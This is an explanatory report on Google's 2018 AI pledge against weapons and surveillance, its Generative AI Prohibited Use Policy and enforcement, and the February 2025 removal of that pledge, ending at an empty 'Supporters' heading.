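# Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and its withdrawn pledge on AI weapons and surveillance

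## Project Maven and the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI Principles, which date from June 2018, state how the company itself will develop and deploy AI. Until 2025 they included a list of applications that Google promised not to pursue, among them weapons and some forms of surveillance. Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a notice from the US privacy organisation EPIC. A separate document, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, lists what users may not do with Google products that generate text, images and other content. The best known of these is Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that Google uses in a chatbot and other services.

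Google's AI Principles bind Google itself, which wrote them, interprets them, and can change them without anyone's consent. An acceptable use policy, which is a provider's rules on what customers may do with its product, binds customers because they accept it as part of the terms of service. The provider can normally cut off access for customers who break the rules. Whether Google should build a targeting system for an air force was therefore a matter for the AI Principles, while an air force that wants to pick targets with Gemini has to check the user rules and its own contract with Google. The distinction is less clear when Google sells general-purpose tools to a military, because Google hasn't built anything that looks like a weapon and the customer decides what to use the tools for.

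### Project Maven

Google's 2018 pledge grew out of one fairly small contract. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to speed up its adoption of machine learning. The department's drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to develop software that would detect vehicles and other objects in the footage and label them in as many as 38 categories. The system could also track individuals as they traveled to and from different places.

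In March 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in Project Maven in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google was giving the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, its open-source software for building machine learning systems, and helping analysts use it to recognise objects in unclassified images. A spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". That description fits the image flagging better than the operation around it. Conger and Cameron also reported that the military had been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, and that Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, had spoken of people and computers working together to help weapon systems detect objects.

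Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, when word spread on an internal mailing list. A letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, soon followed. It had more than 3,100 signatures when the press first covered it in April, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and over 4,000 by the start of June. IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprinted the letter's two demands in full: that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

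Much of the letter concerned Google's reputation, including damage to its brand, difficulty hiring, and association with arms makers such as Raytheon. The signers also argued that Google would have little control over how the military used its technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily put the software to other uses once Google had delivered it.

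About a dozen employees resigned by mid-May. One later news story said "dozens", but the reporters who spoke to those leaving did not. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described varied reasons for the resignations. Some employees thought that humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others had lost faith in executives who, they felt, no longer listened. Gizmodo also noted that if Google was supplying only open-source software, the Pentagon could keep using it without Google, so a withdrawal would deny the military little more than the help of Google's engineers.

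On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that the 18-month contract, signed in September 2017, would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reports that she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The signers had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but Google chose to let it expire. Google answered their second demand with the AI Principles, which Pichai published on 7 June 2018.

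### The wording of the pledge

Most of the document consisted of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The pledge came after them, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". There Google undertook not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where there was "a material risk of harm", Google would go ahead only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with "appropriate safety constraints".
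2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Surveillance technology, if it collects or uses information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Each item has a qualifier that someone had to interpret. The item on overall harm is a test, tilted towards caution, in which Google itself weighed benefits against harms.

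Whether the weapons item applied to a technology depended on its main purpose. The item would cover software that guides a missile. Software that labels trucks in a video is harder to classify, because its principal purpose is labelling even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target, and it is arguable whether such help is "direct". But the word "implementation" allowed a reviewer to consider how a customer used a tool, and not only why Google had made it. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear which weapons the phrase was meant to cover.

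Critics objected that the surveillance pledge relied on norms that were themselves disputed. Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* quotes Peter Asaro, an academic who had helped organise a letter from researchers against Maven, as saying that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance "are all contested". The digital rights group EFF wanted Google to tie the pledge's wording to a published standard, the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, so that it could not mean whatever most governments already do. Many states spy on one another's citizens, so a very intrusive system might otherwise be allowed. Amnesty International's *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google’s new principles* (2018) contains the same complaint about the item on international law: "who decides what is 'widely accepted'?"

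Still, the pledge had some substance. EFF called the principles a good first step, and Google's cloud division told its customers on the same day that it would give up certain kinds of government contract. Its statement was broader than the pledge, because it said Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" without mentioning principal purposes. But Google also admitted in the same post that it "can not control all downstream uses of our technology", which is close to what the protesters had argued about Maven.

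Many of the protesters had wanted Google to give up military work, but Pichai's post said the company would continue it and named five areas: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that Google would actively look for more.

Between the forbidden and the expressly allowed lay dual-use technology, meaning technology with both harmless and harmful applications. For this Google listed four factors:

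- the primary purpose and likely use of the technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
- whether Google was offering something unique or something generally available
- whether the use would have a significant impact
- whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing a custom solution

The post gave no weights or thresholds, so two honest readers could judge Maven very differently. Google said it had provided open-source tools that anyone could download, which favours the project on availability and on Google's involvement. The protest letter described "a customised AI surveillance engine", which counts against the project on involvement, and the ease of moving from finding vehicles to striking them counts against it on adaptability.

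The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* reports that a company representative said Google would probably not have joined Maven had the principles existed earlier. The article describes the drone work as "non-offensive" and so hypothetically permitted under the new rules, but paraphrases the representative as considering it too close for comfort. A spokesperson similarly told WIRED that Maven did not follow the spirit of the guidelines, according to *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*, available on Portside. If the work was permitted, the text alone would not have kept Google out of the project that prompted it. Staying out would have depended on the caution of the executives interpreting the text, who in June 2018 had just faced a staff revolt.

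### Who applied it

Google applied the pledge itself, and by the end of 2018 it had set up internal review groups, with a panel of senior experts and, for the hardest cases, a council of senior executives. 9to5Google reported that they had carried out more than 100 reviews and had put a general-purpose facial recognition service on hold. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes a procedure modelled loosely on case law. Any team could ask for advice. Reviewers identified the relevant principles, analysed the likely benefits and harms, consulted internal specialists, looked at precedents and decided whether to go ahead. The executive council made decisions that might affect several products. In 2022 Google moved its central team for this work, Responsible Innovation, into its compliance office.

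The process did stop or alter some products, but everyone in it worked for Google. Before the principles came out, one employee told WIRED that such rules would be hard to trust if only the company interpreted and enforced them, because business concerns could skew the decisions. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, recommended an independent ethics board.

In 2019 Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to "question our assumptions", according to Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, quoted in ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reports that Google shut the council down after about a week, amid a dispute over one member's social views. The council could only advise, and no outside body ever had the power to enforce the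 pledge. Critics, including Corporate Accountability Lab in *Google Breaks Its Promise to Use AI Technology Only for Good* (2021), had objected from the start that the principles were not binding. Google could also change them, and the PDF edition, Google's *AI Principles*, ends the list of forbidden applications with a warning that "this list may evolve".

### The JEDI bid

The first public test of the principles came within four months, over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion for a cloud computing system that could hold classified military data. Google had said in June that it would pursue parts of the work if they fitted the principles. It dropped out on 8 October 2018, days before bids were due.

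Google gave the press two reasons for not bidding on the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract lay outside its government certifications, The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* reported. Google had only provisional clearance to handle government data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances, according to Firstpost's *Google to no longer bid for $10 billion cloud computing Pentagon data*. Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner. Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away* quotes it as saying that, had the contract been open to several vendors, it "would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it".

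It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed. Google might well have lost the contract anyway, in which case it gave up little by citing its ethics. Google said only that it could not be sure JEDI would comply with the pledge, without claiming that it was a weapons project. That is a strict way to apply the pledge to general-purpose computing, because the supplier rarely knows every use in advance.

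### Project Nimbus

Google was less strict in 2021. That April, Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon had won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state. The ministry named the defence establishment among the customers. In May, Israeli and trade press reported that the contract barred the companies from refusing service to particular government bodies, including the military, and from halting services under boycott pressure.

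Those reported terms matter because Google defended the deal mainly by pointing to its rules for customers. The company said that Israeli ministries had agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons" (Fortune, 2024). An acceptable use policy is useful to the extent that the provider can withdraw the service. If the reports are right, Google had given up much of that power over the customer whose conduct was in question. It might still have objected to a particular use, but it could not easily have refused the military as a customer.

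There were also signs that the army did use Nimbus. In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited the Nimbus cloud with "phenomenal things" in battle, but declined to give details. The official did not distinguish Google's services from Amazon's, so the remark does not prove that Google's AI was involved, but it is hard to reconcile with the description of Nimbus as a contract for civilian ministries. Press reports in December 2024 said that months before the signing, Google's lawyers had worried that its services could facilitate human rights violations in the West Bank. Google signed the contract even though the pledge covered this concern.

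Open opposition inside the company began in October 2021 with an anonymous letter from Google and Amazon workers. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it by then, according to *We are Google and Amazon workers. We condemn Project Nimbus*, the Wisconsin Muslim Journal's reprint of the letter. They asked their employers to leave Project Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. The No Tech for Apartheid campaign took up the cause, and the war in Gaza strengthened it.

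In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer named Hatfield shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide", and Google fired him. He said in TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* that he had first put his questions to Google's leaders without success, and that he thought the company wanted "a kind of chilling effect". On 16 April dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the cloud division's chief executive, Thomas Kurian. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google fired 28 people, and the organisers said the total soon reached 50. The campaigners accused Google of dismissing some who had taken no direct part, which Google denied. They said that in three years of protest they had "yet to hear from a single executive about our concerns".

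Dissent continued after the dismissals. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, urged Google to end its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff and argued that such work violated Google's AI Principles. Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* reported the letter that August, citing an article in TIME.

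Six years earlier, a similar appeal had ended a contract, though it had about twenty times as many signatures. But Google kept the Nimbus contract and dismissed protesters. By May 2026, Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's staff had limited leverage.

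## What the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids and how it is enforced

When Google defended Project Nimbus, it pointed to rules that its customers had accepted. Its main rules for generative AI are in the short *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Google last modified the policy on 17 December 2024, and that version was still in force in September 2026. The policy applies to generative AI in Google products and services "that refer to this policy", so a product is covered only if Google's terms for it mention the policy.

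### Four groups of prohibitions

Google sorts the prohibited activities into four groups:

1. Dangerous or illegal activities. The examples include child sexual abuse, terrorism, self-harm and instructions for making illegal substances. Google also puts tracking people without their consent here, along with certain automated decisions about people's rights.
2. Compromising security. Users may not produce spam, phishing messages or malware, disrupt anyone's infrastructure, or manipulate a model to get around its safety filters.
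3. Sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities. This group covers pornography, hate speech, harassment and content that facilitates violence.
4. Misinformation and misrepresentation. The examples are fraud, impersonation, false claims of expertise, misleading claims about government or health, and passing off AI output as purely human work. All but the first apply only when the user means to deceive, so an obvious parody of a politician is allowed.

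Google introduces each list with the word "includes", so the lists are not complete. This lets the company act against dangers it did not foresee, but leaves users to guess what else is forbidden.

The policy's last sentence allows Google to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". These exceptions can apply to all four groups of prohibited uses.

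### The changes since March 2023

The first version, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dates from 14 March 2023. Google announced the 2024 version in a blog post, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which said the update "does not introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". Google said it was simplifying the language and adding clear examples. The trade press accepted this, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* reported that the update clarified existing rules "without adding new restrictions".

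That is roughly true of the restrictions. Google gave two examples of conduct that the new text explicitly bans: intimate images made without the subject's consent, and phishing or malware. The 2023 version already named phishing and malware. It did not name non-consensual intimate images, but its bans on sexually explicit content and harassment would have covered most of them. The 2024 text also mentions biometric data and misleading claims about democratic processes for the first time, though the older, more general bans already covered much of this.

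But Google also loosened several rules, and its announcement mentioned only the new exceptions.

| Subject | March 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Ban in any domain affecting people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment or housing | Ban only in high-risk domains, "without human supervision", and where the decision materially harms someone's rights |
| Unfair or adverse impacts | Ban on content that may have them, particularly in relation to protected characteristics | No such clause |
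| Exceptions | Only for sexual content with a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose | Possible for every rule, on the same four grounds or for public benefit |
| Tracking people without consent | Ban | Ban |

The policy's 2023 wording prohibited an insurer, for example, from using Gemini to automate the rejection of claims. The 2024 wording allows this if a person supervises the process, but Google does not define supervision, so an employee who approves hundreds of rejections an hour might count as a supervisor.

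Google has a partial defence here. In 2023 the clause on automated decisions was in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so the insurer could have argued that it covered only deceptive decisions. Google removed that argument by moving the clause to the group on dangerous and illegal activities. A complete ban would also have been hard to reconcile with Google's sales of AI to banks and healthcare companies.

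Google removed the clause on unfair or adverse impacts without replacing it. Illegal discrimination still breaks the policy, because users may not violate the law or other people's rights. But the policy no longer bans unfair treatment that is legal, which could include a great deal in a country with weak discrimination law. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of health models for developers, came out only a month before the update. It contains both the clause on unfair impacts and the unconditional rule on automated decisions, so Google evidently still considered them workable for at least one product.

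The exceptions became broader but discretionary. In 2023, sexual content with an artistic or documentary purpose fell outside the ban, so a filmmaker didn't need to ask permission. Now Google "may make exceptions", so the filmmaker depends on Google's discretion, but users in every other area could also be exempted. The public-benefit ground is new. It is slightly looser than the 2018 pledge's test for overall harm, because substantial benefits need only outweigh the harms, not substantially outweigh them.

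Google's announcement described the exceptions as covering "educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases". It left out the policy's exception for public benefit and included journalism, which the policy does not mention. The claim that the update brought no new policies is therefore true only if "policy" means "prohibition".

### How Google enforces the policy

Google explains its enforcement against individual users on a help page with the same title as the policy. The process has four steps:

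1. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, such as attempts to get around safety protections or to create intimate images of someone without consent.
2. If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email, or both.
3. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the person's use of its generative AI products, their Google account, or both.
4. A user whose account Google has restricted can appeal through a link in the notice.

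The third step is a serious threat to an individual, because the same account often holds years of email, documents and photographs. The help page does not state how many violations count as "repeated" or who decides an appeal.

The policy and the help page also give no figures for confirmed violations, restricted accounts or successful appeals. They do not specify who grants exceptions, how a user can request one, or whether Google records the ones it grants. An outsider cannot tell from them whether Google enforces the rule on tracking people as firmly as the rule on phishing. The help page gives five examples of the misuse that Google looks for, and none mentions tracking, violence or automated decisions.

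### Developers and cloud customers

Companies and public bodies usually reach Gemini in other ways. Some build software that uses the models through a programming interface, the Gemini API. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require these developers to comply with the Prohibited Use Policy. Others buy Gemini through Google Cloud, the company's business computing service. Google's service-specific terms incorporate the current version of the policy into its cloud acceptable use policy. If Google rewrites the policy, its cloud customers' obligations change without a new contract.

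The same terms make customers "solely responsible" for their use of safety settings, the adjustable filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests and outputs. This applies even when Google changes the filters on a customer's instructions. So a customer may have weaker filters than an ordinary Gemini user, as long as it still obeys the written rules. Google then depends more on monitoring to discover a breach. Customers are also solely responsible for the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their behalf with or without supervision.

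Google added a clause on monitoring for generative AI abuse to its general cloud terms in October 2024. Google's online documentation as of November 2026 describes the procedure. Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan for suspicious activity. If something needs further investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Google may suspend or end the service if the customer does not address the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

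However, this procedure covers only customers who use Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are still forbidden to misuse the service, but by default Google does not log the prompts that would help it detect misuse. Google sells to US public agencies on a version of that agreement, so many government customers are probably exempt from logging too.

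Google monitors the use of some other companies' models more closely than the use of most of its own. Its cloud offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google classes the most powerful of these, including Claude Mythos and GPT Astra, as "Advanced AI". Under Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, customers must let Google store prompts and outputs outside their own accounts for up to 30 days. Google can review this data with automated tools or, where necessary, human readers, and one stated purpose is to detect breaches of the Prohibited Use Policy. The addendum overrides customers' earlier choices about data storage, though some model providers can approve exemptions.

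By contrast, the only Gemini model on Google's list for extra logging in November 2026 was Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Even for that model, Google keeps the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not read them by default if the customer has a master agreement. Google is therefore technically able to monitor large customers closely, and its light monitoring of their Gemini use is a choice about contracts and confidentiality. Businesses have good reasons to want confidentiality, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or patient records.

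### Weapons and surveillance

The Prohibited Use Policy does not contain the words "weapon" or "military". Clauses that Google wrote for a much wider group of users therefore determine whether an army may use Gemini to choose targets, or a police force may use it to follow suspects.

The clause on violence is the best basis for arguing that the policy forbids targeting. Users may not generate or distribute content that facilitates violence, and Google makes no explicit allowance for lawful violence. A list of targets for an air strike facilitates violence in the ordinary sense of the word, whoever authorised the strike. But the neighbouring items are hate speech, harassment and pornography, and a defence ministry's lawyers would argue that the whole group concerns abuse by private users. They would find support in the cloud acceptable use policy, where Google lists violence that can cause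 death or injury as a form of "illegal activity", since killing an enemy soldier in wartime is often legal.

The clauses on illegal activity have the same limitation. A government writes and can change much of the law that applies to its own forces, so these clauses constrain it mainly when it breaks its own rules. They might also apply when it breaks international law, but Google refers only to "applicable law" and does not say who would decide.

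The policy forbids users to track or monitor people "without their consent". Its clause on personal data and biometrics forbids only uses that lack "legally-required consent", but the tracking clause has no such qualifier. Read literally, the tracking clause would bar police with a court order from monitoring a suspect without the suspect's consent, even if the law did not require that consent. On that reading, the rule for users is stricter than the 2018 pledge, which ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms.

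Google probably does not read the clause so literally. The wording is also clumsy, because it bans "content" that tracks people, and tracking is something a system does. An agency could argue that it had collected its data by other means and was using Gemini only to summarise them, or that it was following vehicles and not people. Google wrote a clearer ban where it wanted one, in its cloud terms, which forbid customers to use a celebrity-recognition feature for "any surveillance-based purpose".

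The rule on automated decisions offers little protection against military use. Google lists employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare only as examples of high-risk domains, so policing or combat could count too. But human supervision satisfies the rule, and an officer who approves each target a model generates is arguably supervising it, even with only seconds to check.

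The security rules more clearly restrict some government work. An intelligence agency that used Gemini to write malware would break them, since Google makes no allowance for lawful hacking. But Google could use the exceptions clause to waive these restrictions or any of the others. A government could argue that national security is a substantial benefit to the public, and the policy doesn't require Google to disclose that it agreed.

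Google's contracts with cloud customers address weapons more explicitly. On 23 June 2026, Google merged its separate rules for Google Maps Platform, its mapping service for developers, into the cloud acceptable use policy. This added a clause on weapons, which the February 2026 version did not mention. The clause covers only the mapping service, and it bars helping with the use of weapons only where that use would probably be unlawful.

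Google's master agreement for US public agencies contains a much stronger restriction. A 2025 copy bars customers from using Google's services for "High Risk Activities", defined as activities in which the use or failure of a service could be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage, "such as the creation or operation of weaponry". The ban applies even if the activity is legal. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google extended a similar ban in its general cloud terms to AI agents in October 2026.

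The ban on high-risk activities seems partly meant to protect against lawsuits, because it covers the failure of a service as well as its use. It would clearly exclude running a missile system on Google Cloud, but as with the 2018 pledge, it is less clear whether it would cover image analysis like Project Maven's. The parties can also amend the agreement in writing, so a military customer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms. Classified work requires different terms anyway, because Google's standard cloud terms forbid customers to store or process classified information.

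Other AI companies mention weapons in their general usage rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban the development, procurement and use of weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence work. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans producing or designing weapons, but lets the company adjust its restrictions by contract for selected government customers. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models from April 2025, bans military and warfare uses, although Meta had announced in November 2024 that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. These rules on weapons are clearer for ordinary customers than Google's, but all three companies have left room to work with governments.

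## The February 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles and the first reactions

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the 2018 pledge from its AI Principles. Since then, most of its published bans on particular uses of AI have applied to customers rather than to Google itself.

### The announcement

Google announced the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. The post began with Google's annual report on responsible AI and an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for dangerous capabilities in its most powerful models. A later section, "Updating AI Principles", presented three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention that the old principles had listed forbidden applications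 or that the new ones did not.

Reporters found the deletion by comparing versions of the page. For the Bloomberg report *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots of the old text. TechCrunch credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first, according to the excerpt in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. For *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found all four exclusions in an archived copy from 30 January, so Google removed them no more than a few days before the announcement.

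Google added little when journalists asked about the change. It sent Bloomberg a link to the blog post and gave the news agency AFP the same answer, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. A spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

### The two texts compared

Google's 2025 document has three principles with eleven bullet points under them. The bullets describe what Google will do, such as advancing research and working with governments, and none names an application that Google will refuse.

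| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it, with safety constraints | A general test that likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
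| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, but a general promise to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The 2018 principles already contained the test of benefits against risks in two places, though the table may make it look newer. One version was in the pledge, under overall harm, and also required safety constraints. The other was in the first of the seven objectives, where Google said it would proceed if the "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The 2025 wording is very close to that objective, so Google kept the general test and dropped the pledge's version.

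Under the 2018 principles, a project had to pass the general test and fall outside the four exclusions. A guided missile might have offered large benefits to a country defending itself, but Google would still have had to reject it because its principal purpose was to injure people. Under the 2025 text, Google can approve the missile if it judges the benefits large enough.

The AI Principles still mention international law and human rights, but now list them among the aims of Google's oversight, next to users' goals and social responsibility. The text does not rank these aims, which matters when the user is an army whose goals conflict with someone's rights. The 2025 clause is broader in that it applies to development and deployment in general, while the 2018 item covered only technologies whose purpose was unlawful. But a reviewer could use the 2018 item to reject a project, whereas the 2025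 clause mainly requires Google to have suitable procedures. In its blog post, Google makes a firmer promise that its work will "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but the AI Principles do not include it.

Google also removed the four factors for judging technology with both harmless and harmful uses. In the post, Manyika and Hassabis kept parts of two, saying that Google would consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. They did not explain how this would affect a decision. The new principles and the post both omit the factor about how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use.

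### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis gave three main reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and other bodies, including the G7 group of large economies and the International Organization for Standardization, had published common frameworks for developing it safely. There was also a global competition for AI leadership, and they wrote that "democracies should lead" and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

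None of this directly explains why Google should drop a ban on weapons. The best case for the first reason is that a ban based on principal purpose does little when the product is a general model, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, whatever a customer does with it. Hassabis also argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), published ten days after the announcement, that many capable Chinese, Western and open-source models were now available and that "a lot of that is commoditized now". If a military can get a similar model elsewhere, Google prevents less harm by refusing to supply one. That is a reasonable argument about selling standard tools, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that Google designs to order.

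The argument from shared frameworks is weaker still, because Google had no outside rule on weapons to cite when it removed its own. It gave the example of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but that framework is voluntary and does not list forbidden weapons. The European Union's AI Act is binding and restricts some surveillance, including live facial recognition in public places, but it excludes military uses, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). Even DeepLearning.AI, an education company that supported Google's decision, conceded in its newsletter article *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* that "no widely accepted global framework governs uses of AI in combat".

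The appeal to democracy is a serious argument for working with democratic governments, which the 2018 pledge had never forbidden. When Axios asked Hassabis where Google could help, he mentioned defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Google had expressly allowed military cybersecurity work in 2018, and a defence against biological attack would not normally have counted as a weapon under the pledge. His examples therefore support closer cooperation with governments, but Google could have done that work without deleting the weapons item.

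Some observers suspected other motives because of the timing. Fortune noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration, and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. EPIC also linked the change to the rescinded order. The new administration plausibly made the decision easier, but nobody produced evidence that it caused the change. Google's competitors had begun to loosen their military restrictions in 2024, before Trump took office, so commercial pressure could also explain it.

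### Product rules in place of the pledge

In the section on the principles, Manyika and Hassabis reminded readers that Google still had product policies and terms of use, with "prohibitions like illegal use of our services". They seem to have wanted to reassure people that limits remained.

One advantage of such rules over the pledge is that they apply to what a customer does. If a government agency used Gemini to track journalists, Google could enforce its user rules even though it had built Gemini for other purposes.

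But rules for users can't replace a limit on Google itself, because they don't limit which work Google accepts. The example Manyika and Hassabis chose is also narrow. Most weapons are legal for the armies that buy them, and so is much government surveillance, but the pledge had excluded weapons whether or not they were legal. Google can also relax its user rules for a customer in private, whereas the pledge was public and reporters noticed its removal within hours.

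### Employees and former employees

Some staff responded with jokes on Memegen, Google's internal message board. Business Insider saw several of the posts, including one that showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" and another that quoted the line "Are we the baddies?" from a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers. A handful of memes is poor evidence of what most employees thought, but it shows that this was still a sore subject inside the company.

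The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents a small part of the workforce, objected to how Google had made the decision. Its president, the software engineer Parul Koul, told WIRED that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting employees or the public, although staff had long felt that it should not build weapons. Executives answered questions about the change at an all-staff meeting on 12 February, The Guardian reported. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that some of the strict prohibitions of 2018 no longer suited the more nuanced discussions the company was having, and that benefits still had to substantially outweigh risks. This was franker than the blog post, because Walker acknowledged that there had been prohibitions and that Google now found them too rigid, but it did not address Koul's complaint about consultation.

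Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that Google had erased the work of many people inside and outside the company. She expected that it would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Hassabis partly addressed such concerns when he told Axios that he did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, though he added that some countries were building them anyway. His opposition was a personal view that does not appear in the new principles. It also leaves out weapons that a human operates, which the 2018 pledge had covered.

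### Human rights groups and senators

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law, since Google could abandon its own red lines so suddenly. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) likewise called on states to regulate and on Google to restore its commitments. Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance, drones for semi-automated strikes, and software that generates targets. EPIC also wanted Google to honour its earlier promises and put preventing harm ahead of profit.

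Some of these statements made the old pledge sound stronger than it was. Human Rights Watch described it as excluding AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, but Google had excluded only surveillance that violated international norms. It is also debatable whether the pledge's weapons clause covered software that generates targets. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles.

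It did, however, point out that Google's workers had lost a published promise they could cite when they opposed a project. The DeepMind employees who protested in May 2024 had cited it, though they did not get their way. An employee who makes the same case today has to argue that Google has weighed benefits and risks wrongly, usually without seeing the information that executives used.

Critics were equally unhappy with the new language on human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called it "almost meaningless" and said that Google needed to justify the change and detail which safeguards it would adopt. Hassabis responded that Google remained committed to international law and had "the right committees" and the right senior people to weigh difficult cases. NYU Stern had asked for safeguards that outsiders could check, and Hassabis offered none, though his answer may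 be enough for people who already trust Google's executives.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2025) dated 19 February, Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch asked Pichai why Google had removed the limits, and whether it had developed or deployed surveillance that violated international norms or anything that could be considered a weapon. They also wanted Google to promise to consult workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They asked for written answers by 7 March.

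### Supporters

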